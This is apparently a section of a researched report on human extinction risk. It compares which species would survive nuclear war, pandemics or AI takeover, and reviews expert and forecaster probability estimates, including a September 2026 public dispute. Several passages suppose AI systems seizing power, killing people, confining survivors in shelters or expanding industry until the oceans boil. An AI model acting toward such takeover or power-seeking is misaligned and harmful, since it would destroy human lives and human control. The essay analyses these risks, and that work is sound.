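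Most wild species would be better off without people. Barnosky and colleagues write that people drive other species extinct by taking resources, breaking up habitats, introducing foreign species, spreading disease, killing animals directly and changing the climate. Hunting and land clearance would stop at once, but the carbon dioxide already in the air would take far longer to disappear, and the rats and cats that people brought to islands would stay there.

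Many species could still recover. Barnosky and colleagues count 80 of 5,570 mammal species lost in the past 500 years, which is a high rate by geological standards but only 1.4% of the total. Marshall and colleagues also think there is time to prevent a true mass extinction. Many more species are threatened, and *The end-Cretaceous plant extinction* (2023) gives an estimate of 39.4% for plants. But a threatened species can recover if enough of its members are alive when the threat ends.

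Replacing extinct species would take much longer. Barnosky and colleagues say that a new species usually takes at least hundreds of thousands of years to evolve, and that recovery from a mass extinction probably takes millions.

Abandoned reactors and chemical plants would poison some areas, but animals might still live there, as deer, boar and wolves do on the contaminated, evacuated land around Chernobyl. Pollution may harm individual animals but do less damage to their populations than farming and hunting did.

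This optimism depends on the disease infecting only humans. Human respiratory viruses have killed wild chimpanzees, and the virus that causes COVID-19 spread to farmed mink and wild deer. An engineered pathogen might therefore endanger other apes, which are already rare. Mirror bacteria would be much worse, because they might infect a large share of plants and animals.

### Boiling the oceans with waste heat

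Some of the ways AI might kill people, such as releasing a human virus, would also leave most of nature unharmed. The danger to other species comes mainly from what AIs might build afterwards. Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes an industry that might boil the oceans, dismantle the planet, or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. He does not estimate how much energy any of this would take, but the ocean calculation gives a rough idea.

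Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. People now use about 20 terawatts. An extra 2,000 terawatts of heat, a hundred times as much, would warm the world about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, eventually by about 3 degrees. That much industry would harm many species but would not bring the oceans close to boiling.

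To heat the oceans by 100 degrees in a year, industry would have to release heat at a rate of about 18 million terawatts. This is around 900,000 times the power people use today and a hundred times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Twenty doublings multiply any quantity by about a million, so industry would reach this level in two decades if it doubled every year, or in less than two years if it doubled every month.

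To boil the oceans, AIs would need a source of energy besides the sunlight that already reaches the ground. Solar panels on Earth mostly use light that would have warmed the surface anyway, so covering the continents with them would not be enough. Another source is nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms together. If AIs could build reactors to extract it, they could use the energy in seawater's heavy hydrogen, which is thousands of times the amount needed. They could also collect sunlight in space and send the power down to Earth.

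It is unclear why AIs would keep expanding their factories on Earth until the oceans boiled. Computers have to get rid of their own heat, and today's chips stop working properly not far above the boiling point of water. An AI with good rockets might prefer to put its largest factories in space, where waste heat can radiate away without warming a planet. Boiling oceans are most plausible if several AIs are racing each other and any that slowed down to move its factories would fall behind. The machines would also have to keep doubling without running short of metals or spare parts.

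Industry could destroy most plants and animals long before the sea boiled. If solar panels covered the land, the plants beneath them would get no light, and the animals that eat those plants would starve. Living things would mostly be obstacles. A forest might be useful fuel for an AI still short of power, but not for one that could boil an ocean. On standard estimates, burning all the living matter on Earth would release only about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in a day and a half.

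Microbes might survive underground even if the oceans boiled. Rock gets hotter with depth, typically by about 25 degrees per kilometre, so if the surface stayed at 100 degrees, known microbes could eventually live only in the top kilometre or so. If the surface cooled within a few thousand years, deeper ones might survive too. Dismantling the planet would destroy these refuges, which makes it the clearest case of sterilisation among the outcomes discussed for AI. Doing so would take at least 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, about 400,000 times the energy needed to heat the oceans by 100 degrees, or a week of the Sun's entire output.

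### People in shelters, nature gone

In Greenblatt's shelter scenario, people would outlive the biosphere, even though preserving Earth as well would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. The AI would save only people if it cared too little to use even that much, or if it cared about humans and nothing else. The second reason seems more plausible, because an AI could care about humans without caring about their surroundings. But an AI that learned from human writing would also have read a lot about people who love animals and forests, so it might care about those too.

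People in shelters would need some other species, if only gut bacteria and a few crops. The AI could store the genetic sequences of millions of species using few resources and perhaps recreate them later. Until it did, those species would be extinct in the ordinary sense.

The table compares the main routes. Each row describes what would happen if the disaster occurred, not how likely it is.

| Route | People | Other species |
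|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | Billions may die, but probably not everyone | Up to about half of animal species lost in Kaiho's worst case |
| Pandemic that infects only humans | Billions may die; extinction is possible | Nearly all survive, and many recover |
| Mirror bacteria | Unknown; extinction is possible | Possibly many plants and animals lost |
| AI takeover with little industry on Earth | Anything from few deaths to extinction | Most survive |
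| AI takeover with unlimited industry on Earth | Extinct, or alive in shelters | Nearly all plants and animals lost; microbes may remain |

An AI that killed people with potent greenhouse gases would not fit the fourth row, because the heat would also affect other species.

People could outlive much of nature even without AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Kareiva and Carranza, who argue that civilisation would survive biodiversity loss unless it reached an unlikely extreme, such as 90%. That may be too confident, because farms depend on insects, soil organisms and stable weather, and which species disappear matters as much as how many. But human survival requires much less than civilisation does. A few million people could live on a small number of crops in a world that had lost most of its wild animals.

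### Why it matters what else survives

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every other living thing, as painlessly as he could, before he died. No human would be left to miss the animals and plants, so anyone who still thinks he would do wrong must believe that nature has some value beyond its use to people. On that view, a virus that killed only humans would cause a smaller loss than an industry that killed everything.

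People who care about individual animals rather than species may judge the cases differently. Human extinction would end factory farming, in which billions of animals live in poor conditions. But wild animals starve, freeze and die of disease, often very young. Someone who thinks most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than pleasure might not consider a thriving wilderness a good outcome.

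The survival of other species also affects how much future value would be lost. If another intelligent species evolved, it might eventually have its own science, art and moral ideas. If *F* is the value of all later human history, as in the earlier discussion of Parfit, and *s* is the probability that another species would achieve something equally valuable, then the expected loss from human extinction is (1 − *s*)*F* rather than *F*.

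Nobody knows how large *s* is. Animals have been common for more than 500 million years, and as far as we know only one lineage has produced an industrial civilisation. That suggests it doesn't happen easily, though one example is weak evidence. But apes, elephants, crows and octopuses would survive a human-only pandemic. The small mammals that survived the asteroid took 66 million years to evolve into humans, and Earth should stay habitable for many times that long.

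If only microbes survived, the prospects would be much worse. The first animals appeared roughly three billion years after the first known life, and the ageing Sun may make Earth uninhabitable before animals could evolve again.

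## Probability estimates compared

There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a probability, so analysts have tried other methods. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* covers several of them, including philosophical argument, opinion polls, simple models and fault trees (diagrams of how separate failures could combine), and finds limitations in each. Most of the figures people quote are opinions, some from people who had debated the question for months and others from people who filled in a form at a conference.

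### The questions behind the figures

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the informal Oxford poll from which Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their highest estimate for engineered pandemics. Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, but some participants may have skipped a question because they thought the probability was zero, in which case the medians are too high.

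In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes by 2120. His figures are one person's judgement, and they include existential catastrophes other than extinction.

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast extinction itself, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. They argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and could revise their answers. The specialist groups were small, with 13 people on nuclear war, 29 on AI and seven on engineered pathogens. The funders worried that discussing pathogens might produce dangerous ideas. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that participants therefore answered the pathogen questions in separate surveys, without giving reasons.

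AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes surveys of AI researchers held in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The surveys' best-known question is about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

Every figure in the table except Ord's is a median. Italics mark outcomes that are wider than extinction.

| Year | Who answered | By when | Outcome | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | AI |
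|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Participants at an Oxford conference | 2100 | Extinction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2020 | Toby Ord | 2120 | *Existential catastrophe* | 0.1% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 2022 | Tournament experts, each on their own field | 2100 | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people) | 0.55% | 1% | 3% |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters (73 to 88 people) | 2100 | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people) | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.38% |
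| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | No limit | *Extinction or severe disempowerment* | – | – | 5% |
| 2024 | AI researchers, in a survey of 1,580 | No limit | *Extinction or severe disempowerment* | – | – | 10% |

AI has the highest figure in all four rows that compare the three threats. Superforecasters put nuclear war second, ahead of engineered pathogens, but the order is reversed in the other three rows. Williams reports that biology came last when all the tournament's experts were treated as one group, so the seven specialists may worry more about their own subject than other experts do.

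Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is about five times theirs. Some of that gap probably comes from Ord's wider definition. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, says that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between the risks, though not on their size, but their ratios for AI and nuclear war differ widely.

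Comparing the AI researchers' 10% with an extinction forecast requires guessing how much of the 10% is extinction. If all of it came from AI takeovers, the chance of extinction would be about 2.5% by Greenblatt's estimates and up to 8% by Levin's.

### What AI researchers have said

In the 2023 survey, the question in the table had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 10% from another group, who were asked a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the change of wording seems to have doubled the median.

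AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median had doubled since 2023, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

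The team emailed 19,874 addresses, and about a tenth of the recipients replied. We don't know whether those who didn't reply worry more or less than those who did. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where the team looked for names. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from the spread of answers that the field "can't agree on anything". The quartiles were 1% and 25%, so even in the middle half of the group the highest answers were 25 times the lowest.

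Answers about timing were just as sensitive to wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about the automation of every occupation, which sounds like almost the same event, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a similar question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023. People who attend an event on AI risk are presumably more worried about it than most.

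*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models from 33 developers. The 10% figure agrees with the latest human median, but this adds little evidence because language models learn from what people have written, which includes a great deal about the human surveys.

### From catastrophe to extinction

The tournament's participants also estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. Dividing the median estimate for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how often forecasters expect such a catastrophe to kill everyone.

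| Route and group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens, experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

Each ratio divides the median estimate for extinction by the median estimate for catastrophe. It isn't any one person's estimate of the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction, because the forecaster who gave the median answer to one question may have been far from the median on the other. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 30%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 0.1% and 0.5%. The medians are 10% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 5%. But the forecasters' own ratios are 50%, 1% and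 1.7%, none of which is close to 5%.

The deadline also distorts the ratio. If a war in 2095 killed half of humanity and the last survivors died in 2110, only the catastrophe would count.

Both groups thought a nuclear catastrophe would very probably leave survivors, but they were further apart on nuclear extinction than on nuclear catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could bring a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

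The experts thought an AI catastrophe was nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups' ratios of extinction risk to catastrophe risk are close. The groups seem to have disagreed more about whether an AI catastrophe will happen than about how bad it would be. The high ratios also fit the argument that survivors are in most danger from a threat that can search for them.

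For engineered pathogens, the ratio was 33% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. Seven experts are too few to rely on, and discussion of other topics during the tournament didn't bring the groups closer together. By the end, the superforecasters had lowered their extinction estimate about tenfold, while the experts had raised theirs slightly. For natural pathogens, even the experts' ratio was only about 1%. They evidently thought engineering could remove most of what saves people from ordinary disease, which Thorstad doubts.

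A similar calculation from Sandberg and Bostrom's poll divides the median estimate for extinction by the median estimate for at least a billion deaths, about 15% of the people alive in 2008. The ratio is 10% for nuclear war, 20% for an engineered pandemic and 100% for AI. The median estimate for superintelligent AI was 5% for both outcomes, so participants apparently expected that a superintelligence that killed a billion people would kill everyone.

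### Testing the forecasters

Much of the disagreement about AI was about timing. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that could replace human labour completely or transform the world just as profoundly.

| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
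| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, with AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, with AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The figures in the first row differ from those in the earlier tables because only some participants took this survey. The experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters' in the first row, but only a little more than twice as high in the last. The later questions did not specify AI as the cause, so other risks may account for some of the increase.

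In a separate project, the institute brought people worried about AI together with sceptics. Neither side changed its mind much about this century. But over the next thousand years, the worried group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30% for a wider set of harms that included large falls in population and widespread misery.

If timing matters this much, it also matters that both groups of forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. The tournament asked 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 whose answers became known. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had thought this 8.6% likely, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that and three other tests of AI, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability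 of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

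The institute found no significant link between how accurately people forecast the near future and their views about extinction. We therefore can't yet use short-term accuracy to choose between long-term estimates.

The results weaken the superforecasters' record as a reason for trusting their low figure for AI. Anyone who gave a low figure because AGI seemed far away now has a reason to raise it. But Hadshar reports that some participants had a different reason, which an AI winning a mathematics medal doesn't affect. They thought that millions of people live in such remote places that an AI would have little incentive to make the effort to kill them.

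To try to reward good forecasts for dates too distant to check, the organisers also scored participants on how well they predicted the others' answers. Those who scored best were less worried about AI. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% among the top fifth of experts and 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters. But the top fifth of experts was only five people, and predicting other participants' answers is a different skill from predicting future events.

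The questionnaire may have strongly influenced some answers. The tournament's materials on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. When the organisers surveyed the public about extinction, the median estimate was 5% with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another that asked for odds and gave different examples.

### Extrapolating from past deaths

One could leave opinions out and extrapolate from past disasters. Vasco Grilo, who recorded the numbers behind Rodriguez's odds, has tried this for wars, terrorism and epidemics. For epidemics, he estimated what share of humanity they killed in each year from 1500 to 2023. He then fitted a power law, the kind of curve that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, to the worst years:

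*P*(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)<sup>*a*</sup>

Here *X* is the share of humanity that dies in a year, and *m* and *a* are numbers that make the curve fit the data. The yearly chance that everyone dies is the value of the curve at *x* = 1.

Grilo's estimate depends heavily on how many bad years he includes. One choice gives a 0.08% chance of extinction a year, or about 8% a century, while using only the two worst years, 1519 and 1520, gives about 10<sup>−34</sup> a year. He estimates that epidemics killed 10.1% of humanity in one of those years and 10.3% in the other. The curve fitted to them has to fall by half between these nearly equal death tolls, which makes it so steep that extinction, a toll about ten times higher, becomes practically impossible. Grilo says two years are clearly too few, and concludes that a pandemic could possibly cause extinction.

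For wars, the same kind of curve gave an astronomically low probability. But of the many other curves fitted to the war data, most gave results between zero and 5% a year. At 5% a year, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a century, so we can dismiss the top of that range. A curve that fits the known death tolls well can still be useless for estimating the chance of a war that kills everyone.

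Conditions have also changed since the worst years in Grilo's records, which include the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. No large population today is isolated from common diseases in the way the Americas were, so extrapolating from these records may overstate the danger of natural disease. There are no past cases of an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover to extrapolate from.

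Grilo points out that epidemics have tended to kill a smaller share of humanity over the past five centuries, even as technology became cheaper and more powerful. This is a fair reason not to assume that new technology must make disease worse. But for most of that time nobody could alter a pathogen's genes, so the trend mainly reflects better medicine and living conditions.

Nuclear weapons have only a short history. Most forecasters in the tournament put the past rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted those attacks as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team said such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more.

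### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, many more people learned that AI researchers make such estimates. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote a post accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. It had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

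Hubinger's estimate is a far stronger claim than the latest median among AI researchers, though the figures are similar. His covered only extinction within ten years, while the researchers' estimate had no time limit and included disempowerment. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10% in a decade would become 65% in a century, though he may expect most of the danger in a few years around the arrival of superintelligence. The tournament's AI experts had given only 1.1% by 2050.

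The time span changed again as the news spread. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) refers to AI wiping out humanity "this decade", which ends several years before Hubinger's ten-year period.

Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano wrote that "most people could die" if people permanently lost control of superintelligence. Although the headline refers to extinction, these quotes describe only loss of control and mass death.

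International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton telling the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". But he said that nobody knows how to estimate it, and he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a longtime critic of these fears, also calls any figure a wild guess, according to Axios, but he considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The superforecasters likewise thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill 10% of humanity, but they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction. LeCun's ranking may therefore not hold for extinction, even if it is right for mass deaths.

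Higher estimates appeared later in interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, published with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that its sample is not representative, since it found interviewees through its own contacts and many of them work on safety.

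*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time limit. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI estimated 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures with Hubinger's would not make sense, because they are estimates of different things.

Axios explains that people in AI laboratories sometimes use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That makes the number less alarming in one way, since nobody calculated it. But uncertainty alone is no reason to choose 10% over 1% or 50%. A researcher who means "I don't know, and it could be high" would be clearer saying that.

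### Using the numbers

The estimates are good enough to show that the risk deserves attention. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI, multiplied by 8.3 billion people, gives more than 30 million expected deaths. The risk would still justify a great deal of work if that figure were ten times too high. It would not if the figure were a million times too high, and the public's answers show that errors of nearly that size are possible when people think about very small probabilities.

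Ranking the risks by probability isn't enough to decide how to divide money for reducing them. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. Yet when the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that they may have thought work on AI risk was short of funds. How much a dollar achieves also depends on whether anyone knows how to reduce the risk, which a probability of extinction doesn't measure.

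A low forecast isn't evidence that safeguards are unnecessary. Williams notes that the tournament's participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists may give low figures because they expect governments to restrict AI. If a government decided against restrictions because of such a forecast, the forecast would no longer apply.

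People can also agree on what to do even if one person puts the risk at 2% and another at 20%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

An estimate is more useful when its parts are visible. Hadshar cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the danger from AI by 2070 into steps:

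- a 65% chance that people can build AI systems able to plan and act strategically, at an affordable cost;
- an 80% chance of strong incentives to use them;
- a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than versions that look safe but would seek power;
- a 65% chance that some of them then seek power in ways that do enormous damage.

Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Together they give a 14% chance of damage on the scale of a trillion dollars, and after further steps he arrived at 5% for an existential catastrophe. The inputs are still guesses, but a critic can dispute a particular one and see how much the result changes. For example, if the chance that safe versions are much harder to build were only 10%, the 14% would fall to about 3%.

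Governments could ask forecasters for two estimates, one if a particular law is adopted and one if it isn't. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked biosecurity experts about safeguards on AI models and synthetic DNA. The difference between the two estimates may be more reliable than either estimate alone, because a forecaster who is too pessimistic will probably be too pessimistic in both.
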